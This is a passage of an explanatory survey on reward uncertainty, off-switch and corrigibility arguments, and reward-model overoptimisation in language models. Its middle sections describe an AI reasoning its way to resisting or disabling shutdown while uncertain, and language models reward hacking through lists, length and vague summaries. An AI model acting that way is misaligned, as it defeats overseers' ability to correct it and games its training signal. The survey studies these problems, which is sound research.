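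The researchers tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot could identify each type of terrain in the simpler tests, but in the harder ones it received 50 noisy numbers for each cell and had no label for lava. The robot that used inverse reward design hit lava much less often than one that followed the proxy literally. When two sensors disagreed about unfamiliar cells, it headed for a target that both sensors recognised. The improvement was smaller when the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

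An appendix describes the baseline problem and compares three solutions. If every reward function gives the starting position a value of 0, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If zero is instead set to the average of what the robot met in training, the robot tends to fall back on familiar behaviour. The third option adjusts for how much reward is available overall. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. In a very different environment, familiar behaviour might not be safe or even possible.

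The robot did much better when it took a separate worst case for each step than when it took one for the whole route. The researchers suspect this was because they had only a limited sample of reward functions. A worst case for the whole route needs a single sampled function that gives low reward to every dangerous type of terrain, while a worst case for one step needs only a function that gives low reward to that step's cell.

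Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The feedback contains no more evidence against the gold than against the lava, so the robot can't tell them apart through caution alone. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

### Between the average and the worst case

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) looks for a compromise. It points out that a car that considers only unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy motorway. A car should still treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner needn't be as cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern.

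Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × conditional value at risk,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Conditional value at risk is the average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. Here the outcomes differ because the sampled reward functions differ. An alternative, value at risk, uses only the boundary of the worst 5%, so it ignores how bad things get beyond that point. It is also much harder to optimise, whereas BROIL can find the best policy by linear programming in polynomial time.

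For the assistant's everyday question, the 0.3 hypothesis has a posterior of 2%. The average regret of a brief answer over the worst 5% is about 0.02 × 0.85 / 0.05, or 0.34, and an assistant that considered only this tail would ask. An assistant that gave half the weight to the overall average would score the brief answer at 0.18 and answer without asking. For the lamp, the tail average is about 40.

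BROIL can also measure performance relative to the demonstrator, which again provides a baseline. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, a 2021 follow-up, explains that copying the demonstrator limits the risk when it is uncertain under the posterior whether a feature is good or bad. The AI can do better than the demonstrator by seeking out features that are very likely good and avoiding those that are very likely bad.

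BROIL needs a posterior, but a 2026 paper by Löhr and colleagues combines the same tail measure with a relative-likelihood cut-off. In a simulated driving task, a short route through three hazard cells is better on average than a detour but ends in a crash about 27% of the time. The AI has to plan from a fixed dataset, which may contain few observations of the hazards.

An AI that used the best-fitting crash probabilities and maximised expected reward always took the short route. Adding the tail measure didn't make it safe, because it still took the short route when the data contained no crashes. If the three cells are equally dangerous, each has a crash probability of about 10%, and five crossings of one cell are crash-free 59% of the time. After five crash-free crossings, the best-fitting crash probability is 0, but a cut-off of 1/8 keeps every probability up to about 34%. The AI that combined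 the tail measure with a set of probabilities kept in this way never crashed, however few observations it had, but its average reward was lower because it always took the detour.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built an agent that applies maximin to a set of hypotheses. It can average over hypotheses where there is a basis for probabilities, and plan for the worst case where there isn't. In a simple choice problem with no basis for probabilities, it had lower worst-case regret than a Bayesian agent. Maximin is meant to do roughly this, so the result is mainly a check that the agent works.

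The agent's way of updating is more informative about unlikely hypotheses. After an event, it scores a plan under each hypothesis as

P(event) × value if the event occurs + P(no event) × value if it doesn't.

A hypothesis that made the event improbable stays in the set, but the agent's next action can change that hypothesis's score only slightly. If the plan loses nothing when the event doesn't occur, minimising the worst-case loss in this way is the same as minimising Cattaneo's weighted loss with k = 1. Counting the outcomes that didn't happen also lets the agent stick to its earlier plans. Cheng noted that worst-case planners that ignore those outcomes can't do this in general.

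Planning for the worst case can require a lot of computation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study an AI that repeatedly chooses an action while an adversary picks the outcome's distribution from that action's credal set. The AI has to learn what these sets are. For one family of problems with linear rewards and constraints, they give a polynomial-time method whose total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. But several small extensions are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient method. Regret here is measured against what the AI could guarantee if it knew the true credal sets, which is easier to match than the best action in hindsight.

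### The value of asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how to calculate the value of asking a question. A robot can take an action whose value to a person, U, is unknown, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). If it waits and the person knows U, they allow the action only when U is positive, so the robot can expect E[max(U, 0)]. The value of asking is the difference,

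E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. It is positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. But with only one hypothesis, U is a known number and the two terms are equal, so asking is worth nothing.

For the everyday question, the assistant can give the thorough answer instead of switching off. With the posterior from equal priors, the value of asking is about 0.017, well below the 0.2 penalty for asking. If one reply settled the user's preference for a dozen questions, the value of asking would just exceed the penalty. For the lamp, a brief answer has negative expected value, so the assistant would answer thoroughly if it didn't ask. Asking is worth about 0.78 here, because the user probably does want a brief answer.

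Trimming unlikely hypotheses can remove an AI's reason to ask. Under all three hypotheses that survive a cut-off of 1/8, a brief answer is at least as good as a thorough one, so asking has zero value.

The question about chest pain is different because the twin of the 0.7 hypothesis fits the record equally well. If these are the only two hypotheses, a brief answer is worth 0.85 under the original and −2.20 under the twin. Asking is worth more than 0.2 if the twin's share of the probability is between about 9% and 76%. A rough prior is therefore enough when the assistant can ask, whereas without that option it would need to know whether the share was above or below 28%. Minimax regret over the two hypotheses also favours asking, and requires no prior.

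These calculations assume that people answer correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else aboard. The car has little uncertainty about where to go, and a toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

They also model a person who makes mistakes, using the same logistic formula as for comparisons. If our user approved a brief answer with the same probability as in the ten comparisons, asking would reduce the expected value from 0.76 to about 0.60, even with no penalty for asking. For the lamp, asking would still be worth about 0.60, because under the formula people are very unlikely to approve something that lowers their reward by 100. If 10% of replies were random, asking about the lamp would be worth about 0.48.

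If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the value of asking becomes

σ² × S − |μ| × P(correction),

where S is how strongly the person's decision responds to U, on average, and P(correction) is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. Uncertainty about U makes the robot more willing to wait, but a strong opinion about U or an unreliable person makes it less willing.

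An AI that keeps only the best-fitting hypothesis has no uncertainty that would justify waiting for a person who makes mistakes. If it is sure of the 0.7 hypothesis, waiting for a noisy user is worth 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.595, while answering immediately is worth 0.85. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a similar result for robots that learn from people's stated preferences. If the person is fully rational, the robot always stays under supervision. If the person makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person values. A system that outputs a single predicted reward, as ordinary neural networks do, doesn't meet this condition.

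### Fully updated deference

Uncertainty may give an AI only a temporary reason to defer to people. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes an AI that considers three possible utility functions for its users. It starts to pursue one of them, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that one of the other two must be correct. It doesn't know which, but it believes that if it shuts down, the programmers will achieve fairly high utility under the correct one.

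If a compromise between the two remaining functions would be worth 4, and the programmers would achieve 6 without the AI, shutting down is better than compromising. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that one. If this is worth 10, the AI prefers it to shutting down. An AI that can foresee this may resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

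Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed a version of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about U only by waiting for the person's decision. They warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where else the AI can get information and on whether its uncertainty is calibrated.

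Making an AI believe that it can't learn the correct utility function doesn't make it defer to people. An AI defers because it expects people's actions to reflect that function, which means it can learn by watching them. If nothing it could observe would distinguish the remaining hypotheses, a Bayesian AI averages over them and acts as if the average were its fixed goal. An AI using minimax regret doesn't average, but it wouldn't defer either, because people's instructions wouldn't help it distinguish the hypotheses.

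Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that a fully updated AI has no reason to defer if it has reached the right answer, because shutting it down would then be a mistake by its users' own standards. This argument holds if the true reward was among the AI's hypotheses and the AI interpreted the evidence correctly. The off switch is there in case either condition fails. Arbital accepts the argument under these conditions, but points out that anyone who could guarantee them would already have solved the main problem.

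In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI tries to maximise a human reward that it can't observe. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that if the AI's reward model or prior is wrong, more evidence won't necessarily bring it closer to the truth. The AI may then ignore a shutdown command, and the losses can be large. *Human Control* (2023) adds that a wrong prior undermines instructions precisely when people need them to correct an important error.

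Another reply is that no real AI will finish updating soon, and that in the meantime better models of human preferences might keep up with more capable systems. This seems a reasonable defense of uncertainty as a temporary measure, but it is also another reason not to trim too early. With the assistant's 1/8 set, the value of asking fell to zero after ten choices, when the assistant still had a great deal to learn about the user.

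Developers can also give an AI a reason to accept correction that doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an AI's goal so that it accepts later changes to that goal. Unlike the off-switch result, this method doesn't require the AI to be pursuing a person's utility. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task could justify evading them. An AI built this way would also obey a mistaken instruction to stop. That would be bad in the toddler's car, but it is often worth accepting when the developers don't fully trust what the AI has learned.

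### More uncertainty than the evidence supports

Adding uncertainty to an AI can make it easier to correct, but too much makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this tradeoff with a simulated robot that receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants. If a designer makes the robot treat the signal as less reliable than it is, the robot becomes more likely to wait for the customer. However, it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the true posterior. The loss from excess uncertainty is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

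Lowering the exponent k in Cattaneo's rule has a similar effect. When k is below about 0.43, the assistant asks the user about the everyday question, even though the user's record hasn't changed. An exponent that low gives the ten choices the weight of only about four. Each unnecessary question carries a penalty of 0.2 and improves the answer by about 0.017 on average, so it leaves the user about 0.18 worse off.

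Developers who want to be cautious can include the possible harm in the losses, which doesn't distort the AI's beliefs. This makes the assistant ask about the lamp but not about the train. Added uncertainty would make it more hesitant about both.

A lower k does make sense if the likelihoods exaggerate the evidence. For example, if the user picked several brief answers in the first session because they were in a hurry, the ten choices were not independent, and treating them as four may be more accurate. The extra uncertainty is then justified, because the original calculation was overconfident.

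## What have experiments with language-model reward models found?

Developers usually apply the best-fit policy to language models. They train a single reward model, then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Experiments since 2022 have measured how much of this training can be done before the answers get worse, and tested whether using several reward models helps.

### The true reward rises, then falls

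Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised against them in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and picks the one the smaller reward model scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself to increase that score.

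With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the fitted reward kept rising. To measure the amount of optimisation, the researchers used the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score is approximately

d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling, and

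d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so if the gold score peaked at n = 32, it would take about 59,000 answers to lose the whole gain. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well at n = 60,000.

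Random error in the reward model doesn't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the fitted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. If an answer's fitted reward is 2 points above average, its true reward is on average 1 point above, and noise accounts for the other point. Choosing an answer with a higher fitted reward still raises the expected true reward. The fall therefore suggests that the reward model's errors get worse as optimisation finds more unusual answers, though noise with a different distribution could also contribute.

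Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. A penalty on the KL divergence worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the language model moved from its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, but later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses how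 far a developer should optimise given the number of comparisons, which the original formulas leave open.

### Combining several reward models

A reward ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the system combines. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine them: taking the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

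Suppose five reward models all score answer X at 1, but score answer Y at 4, 1, 1, 1 and 0. With a penalty of half the variance, the three rules give these scores.

| Rule | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.4 | Y |
| Minimum | 1.0 | 0 | X |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.0 | 0.48 | X |

The mean picks Y because one reward model rates it very highly. The other two rules avoid Y because the models disagree about it.

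The researchers used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models. They trained all five on the same comparisons and varied only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when labels were noisy. Using the ensemble's minimum score or a variance penalty led to no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, but using the mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but prevented it completely only with a small KL penalty. Preventing it with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as large,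 which noticeably lowered the final score.

The variance between the reward models' scores helps explain these results. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean seems to have led the language model towards answers that only some of the reward models scored too highly.

However, this kind of test can miss errors that the gold model shares. If the gold model and every model in the ensemble overrate long answers, longer answers will count as an improvement.

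### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three model sizes. For every task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, making 25 per task and size.

The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on new comparisons like those in the training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

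Ensembles did better than single reward models. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's answers 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles whose members had different pretraining. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, but it was trained on the same preference data. Evaluating the results of reinforcement learning with a separately trained language model revealed more reward hacking, which means raising the fitted reward without improving the answer.

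The researchers found five reward hacks that ensembles didn't prevent. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training on the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Models trained on human preferences wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more from the original post. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

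No way of combining scores can fix an error that every member makes. If all five reward models give a bad answer a score of 4, the mean and the minimum are both 4 and the variance is zero. More generally, we can write each member's score as

true reward + shared error + individual error.

If the individual errors are independent with variance s², averaging the rewards from k ensemble members reduces that variance to s²/k but leaves the shared error unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as the ensemble grows, the trained language model similarly approaches the one that training on the members' expected reward would produce. If that expected reward is biased, a larger ensemble reproduces the bias more reliably.

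The two 2023 papers also disagree about the minimum. Coste and colleagues found that it worked well, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that it was generally worse than the other rules and that the mean usually performed best or close to it. Each member's scores include an arbitrary constant, which can distort the minimum. If one member's scores were all 5 points lower than the others', the minimum would always be that member's score, whether or not the members disagreed about which answer was better. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training each member to give the two answers in a pair scores that added up to nearly zero.

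Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the memory and computation that ensembles need. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that training and storing several large reward models takes a lot of both. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with a separate final layer for each member, and takes the lowest of their reward estimates. Sharing most of the network makes an ensemble practical, but it also makes the members more likely to share errors.

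### Mixing the main reward with the worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, looked for a compromise between trusting one reward model and trusting only the lowest score. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model on a reward learned from people. Their method maximises

λ × expected main reward + (1 − λ) × lowest expected reward in the set.

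With λ = 1 the objective is ordinary RLHF, and with λ = 0 only the worst case counts. The reward model has five outputs, or heads, on a shared network. Each head estimates a score and the uncertainty of that score, and the score with the lowest uncertainty becomes the main reward.

A small example with eight prompts and eight answers shows why the set can help. For each prompt, an ideal annotator compares the one correct answer with two others chosen at random and always prefers the correct one. These comparisons don't determine the rewards of the other five answers, so a single reward model can rank one of them first. In the experiment, the language model trained on a single reward model made mistakes. When the researchers added three reward models with different random seeds and set λ to 0.4, the language model learned all the correct answers.

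Yan and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and measured its accuracy on 16 benchmarks. After 200 training steps, accuracy was 0.99% higher than with ordinary RLHF when λ was 0.4, and 1.40% higher when λ was 0.6. After 800 steps, the gains were 2.42% and 2.03%. In a separate comparison, training on the lowest score beat training on the highest on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. They suggest that overrating a bad answer does more damage than underrating a good one, because a question often has several good answers.

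The benchmarks mainly test knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning, so these results are better evidence that the method preserves a model's abilities than that it finds what people value. Some of the benefit may also come from weaker optimisation. Taking the lowest score narrows the range of rewards, bringing them closer to a constant reward, which provides no training signal. When the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers, a constant reward lowered performance least, but taking the minimum of several random scores still lowered it less than using a single one, even though the scores contained no information.

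### Why an ensemble stays close to the best fit

An ensemble can miss plausible hypotheses because its members are usually all trained to maximize likelihood. If five networks were each trained to best fit the user's ten choices, they would all put the chance of "brief" on an everyday question at about 0.7. Their agreement would make that estimate look certain, even though a cut-off of 1/8 also keeps the 0.5 and 0.9 hypotheses.

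Training each network on a random resample of the ten choices would spread the estimates, typically to between about 0.55 and 0.85. Coste and colleagues decided against giving ensemble members less data because this generally makes each one less accurate. In Löhr and colleagues' classifier experiments, an ordinary ensemble had about the same coverage on ChaosNLI as a set with a cut-off of 0.8.

On a large dataset, even ensemble members with nearly the same average fit can have very different likelihoods over the full record. But these differences come from chance variation in training, and the method doesn't search for the alternative reward hypotheses that the feedback leaves open.

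Accidental differences between reward models can still be useful, as the experiments with noisy labels show. All five of Coste and colleagues' reward models learned from the same false labels, yet the ensemble helped more with those labels than without them, so its members must have made partly different mistakes. An ensemble can therefore be much better than one reward model even if it covers only a small part of the set of plausible reward hypotheses.

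The reward hacks suggest that ensembles also miss hypotheses that fit well. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a reward model that ignores lists would probably fit the data about as well as one that rewards them. The preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, and nearly all were much shorter than those the trained model later wrote. A reward that rises with length and then levels off would fit them about as well as one that keeps rising. A likelihood cut-off would allow such hypotheses, but the system would still have to find them.

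### Training hypotheses to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, search for these alternatives directly. Their method, DivDis, trains two or more heads of a network to fit the same labelled data while making statistically independent predictions on unlabelled examples from the new setting. Training the heads only to disagree wouldn't be enough, because one could reverse all the other's predictions while relying on the same feature. DivDis then collects labels for the examples where the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets the most right.

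One test used pictures of land birds and waterbirds. In the training data, every waterbird had water behind it and every land bird had land, so a classifier could get every label right by looking only at the background. The table shows each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. All the methods used two heads or two networks.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
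|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, choosing a member with extra labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Extra labels hardly helped the ordinary ensemble, probably because both of its networks had learned to rely on the background. Asking a question can't identify the right hypothesis if no candidate is close to it. With a suitable pair of candidates, a few labels help a lot. DivDis did better with four labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128.

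DivDis works less well when the training data already contain some evidence against the false feature. On the standard version of CelebA, another image dataset, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for an older method, when the researchers tuned both using group labels. DivDis also needs examples from the new setting in advance. With a supply of unlabelled medical questions, the assistant might be able to find something like the twin of the 0.7 hypothesis, and the user's answer to one of those questions would then help decide between the two hypotheses.

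Concept extrapolation applies a similar idea to goals. A learned goal can extend to a new situation in several ways, and the system tries to identify these before it acts. For example, in the video game CoinRun, an agent trained only on levels where the coin is at the far right may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an algorithm called ACE generalised in one test environment, and describes this as a good start. These results come from classifiers and a game, so it is uncertain whether such methods would find a reward model that is indifferent to lists.

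### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Disagreement can also tell a system which answers to show people. Xie and colleagues, whose method cuts away contradicted reward functions, score a pair of robot movements by

4 × n₊ × n₋ / N²,

where n₊ of the N remaining reward functions prefer the first movement and n₋ do not. An even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36 and unanimity scores 0.

This score ignores how strongly the reward functions disagree. If the chance of "brief" is 0.45 under one hypothesis and 0.55 under another, the score is 1, although the predictions are nearly the same. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.9, the score is 0 because the brief answer is more likely under both. The variance of the predicted chances is instead higher for the second pair, at 0.0225 compared with 0.0025 for the first.

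*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applies the variance rule to a 9-billion-parameter language model. For each prompt, the system generates 16 answers and requests feedback on the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across a 100-member ensemble. In one example about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

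Each ensemble member has a small random network that stays fixed during training and another that learns from the choices. The trained part can correct the random part where there is feedback, but the members can still differ elsewhere. They therefore vary more than the members of an ensemble that differ only through random variation in training. The members share the main network, so the ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

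With fewer than 20,000 choices, the system matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Some of the improvement came from updating the models as feedback arrived, which also helped without the ensemble. The paper predicts a thousandfold reduction in the number of choices needed once the system has been trained on a million, but this is extrapolated from a fitted curve.

The feedback came from a simulator, a larger reward model trained on real human choices. Its choices between answers followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so the system's assumption about noise was exactly right. The same simulator evaluated the final answers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the system learns the simulator's preferences efficiently, but weaker evidence that it would learn as efficiently from people whose choices follow a different pattern.

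Comparing reward models with each other won't reveal an error they all share. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, instead compare a reward model with the language model. They put the reward and the log-probability of each answer on a common scale, then send people the answers where the two differ most. In one case, the reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, although the language model was unlikely to produce it. Neither model had been trained on that category of harm. Adding feedback on the answers with the largest differences improved alignment in two tasks, even when the original reward model was biased. But if the language model shares the reward model's bias toward long answers, this method won't flag those answers either.

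### Pessimism, and the missing test of a cut-off

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) test a pessimistic version of best-of-n sampling. They calculate a confidence interval for each answer's reward and pick the answer with the highest lower limit. Their reward is a weighted sum of 2,048 features from a pretrained language model, which makes the intervals easy to calculate. They fit it to comparisons from 1,500 people, then use it to choose among up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts.

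The intervals can be wide. In one example, two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. A system that used only the best-fit estimates would still treat the first review as better.

A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the chosen answers. The pessimistic version beat the ordinary one in 17 of 20 comparisons across several forms of best-of-n sampling, though usually by only a percent or two. The table shows the results for the simplest form.

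| Candidate answers | Ordinary | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Both versions peaked at 40 candidates and lost about 17% of their score by 128. Pessimism made the chosen answers slightly better but didn't prevent over-optimisation. The intervals account for uncertainty in the weights, but not for anything the 2,048 features leave out or for errors in the assumed form of the reward.

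None of these experiments directly tests a relative-likelihood cut-off on a language-model reward model. The pessimistic method comes closest, because its intervals correspond to a set of weights around the best fit. At the 95% level, this set contains the weights with a relative likelihood (γ) of at least about 0.15, which is the cut-off Wilks's theorem gives for a single number, such as the reward of one answer. For the set to contain all 2,048 true weights at once 95% of the time, the cut-off would have to be about 10⁻⁴⁶⁸. The set can therefore give reasonable intervals for individual answers while almost never containing the true reward function.

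Researchers could test the cut-offs directly with a simulator like the one Asghari and colleagues used. The simulator draws each choice from a known probability, so they could calculate the likelihood of the true reward and compare it with the trained reward model's. They could repeat this with new sets of simulated choices and measure how often each cut-off keeps the true reward. They would also need to check whether their training method finds a reward close to the true one.

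## What if the model of the human is wrong, or people disagree?

Every likelihood depends on both a reward hypothesis and a model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, the true reward can have a very low γ, and even a carefully chosen cut-off may exclude it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a fault in the assistant's log stores each of the user's 10 choices twice. The assistant counts 14 brief choices and 6 thorough ones, and treats all 20 as independent. This squares every likelihood, and therefore every γ. The last column shows the effect of tempering, a possible remedy, on the original 10 choices.

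| Chance of picking brief | γ from ten choices | γ if each choice counts twice | Square root of γ from ten choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.215 | 0.046 | 0.464 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.439 | 0.193 | 0.663 |
| 0.3 | 0.034 | 0.001 | 0.184 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.006 |

With a cut-off of 1/8, the duplicates rule out the 0.9 hypothesis, although the assistant has learned nothing new about the user. For a model with one parameter and plenty of data, a cut-off of 0.15 is meant to keep the true hypothesis 95% of the time, but it does so only about 83% of the time if every label is counted twice, and about 46% if every label is counted ten times.

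Exact copies are easy to find and delete, but partial ones are not. A labeller who misreads the instructions, for example, will repeat the mistake, which makes their answers correlated. In survey statistics, if every pair of n answers has correlation ρ, the n answers are as informative about an average as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. With ρ = 0.2, the user's ten choices are as informative as about 3.6 independent ones.

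Tempering raises each likelihood, and so each γ, to a power between 0 and 1, like the exponent k in Cattaneo's decision rule. A power of 1/2 exactly undoes the double counting. If a system trims its hypotheses, tempering has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. For example, a cut-off of 1/8 with a power of 1/2 keeps the same hypotheses as a cut-off of 1/64 without tempering.

If the ten choices were independent, tempering wastes half the evidence. The 0.3 hypothesis returns to the set, and the assistant needs twenty choices to learn what it could have learned from ten. The right power is also hard to find, because one session with one user gives little evidence of how strongly the choices depend on one another. Tempering also never changes how the hypotheses rank by fit. If a wrong model of the human makes a false hypothesis fit best, that hypothesis still fits best after tempering, and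 with a fixed power the true one still drops out of the set eventually.

### Assuming people are more reliable than they are

The assistant has assumed β = 1 throughout. If it assumed β = 3, it would expect far fewer slips. This would do little harm if the rewards could take any value, because the assistant would infer a difference a third as large and still prefer the brief answer. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves more generally that, when learning from demonstrations, a wrong β doesn't change how the learned reward ranks policies.

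But the assistant's list fixes the rewards at +2.20, +0.85, 0, −0.85 and −2.20. With β = 3, a reward difference of +0.85 implies a 93% chance of picking the brief answer, so three thorough choices out of ten look like strong evidence against that difference, even though it is the true one. The no-preference hypothesis now fits best. The true difference has a γ of 0.23, so a cut-off of 1/8 still keeps it, but after 100 choices in the same proportions its γ would be about 0.0000005, far below the cut-off. Raising β further approaches the hard constraints that left only a tie.

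An ensemble wouldn't reveal the mistake because all its members would share it, a problem that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also describes. It would be better to measure β separately. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes an experiment in which people were given four known reward functions to pursue and answered five questions about each. The researchers fitted β to the answers, then used it to infer an unknown reward. Liu and colleagues instead estimate reliability and reward from the same comparisons, and let reliability vary with the labeller's background. They have to fix part of the reliability formula in advance to separate reliability from the scale of the rewards.

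Some mistakes don't fit any value of β. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead and so walks to a nearby reward without considering a distant one. A system that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage than irrationality of a type the system knew.

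### When a small error in the model becomes a large error in the reward

No model of human choice will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove both a discouraging and an encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

In the discouraging result, the squared error of the best-fitting reward can exceed half the largest possible value even when the real person differs from the assumed model by as little as we like. The example has a single unknown number, θ. People with θ near 0 prefer actions near 0, and people with θ near 1 prefer actions near 1. The real person follows the assumed model except when θ is below 0.001. In that case, the probability density in a tiny interval around the observed action is a billion times higher than the model predicts. The interval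 can be so narrow that the person's actions hardly ever fall in it, so the model is almost right. But if the observed action is 0.9, the system infers a θ near 1, although given how the person really behaves, that action is overwhelming evidence for a θ near 0.

The theorem applies to the single best-fitting hypothesis, and keeping a set of hypotheses works slightly better. Under the system's model, a θ near 0 has a γ of about 0.45 after this one action, so a cut-off of 1/8 would keep it but would drop it after three such actions. Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely in practice, because the person has to behave strangely at exactly the points in the data.

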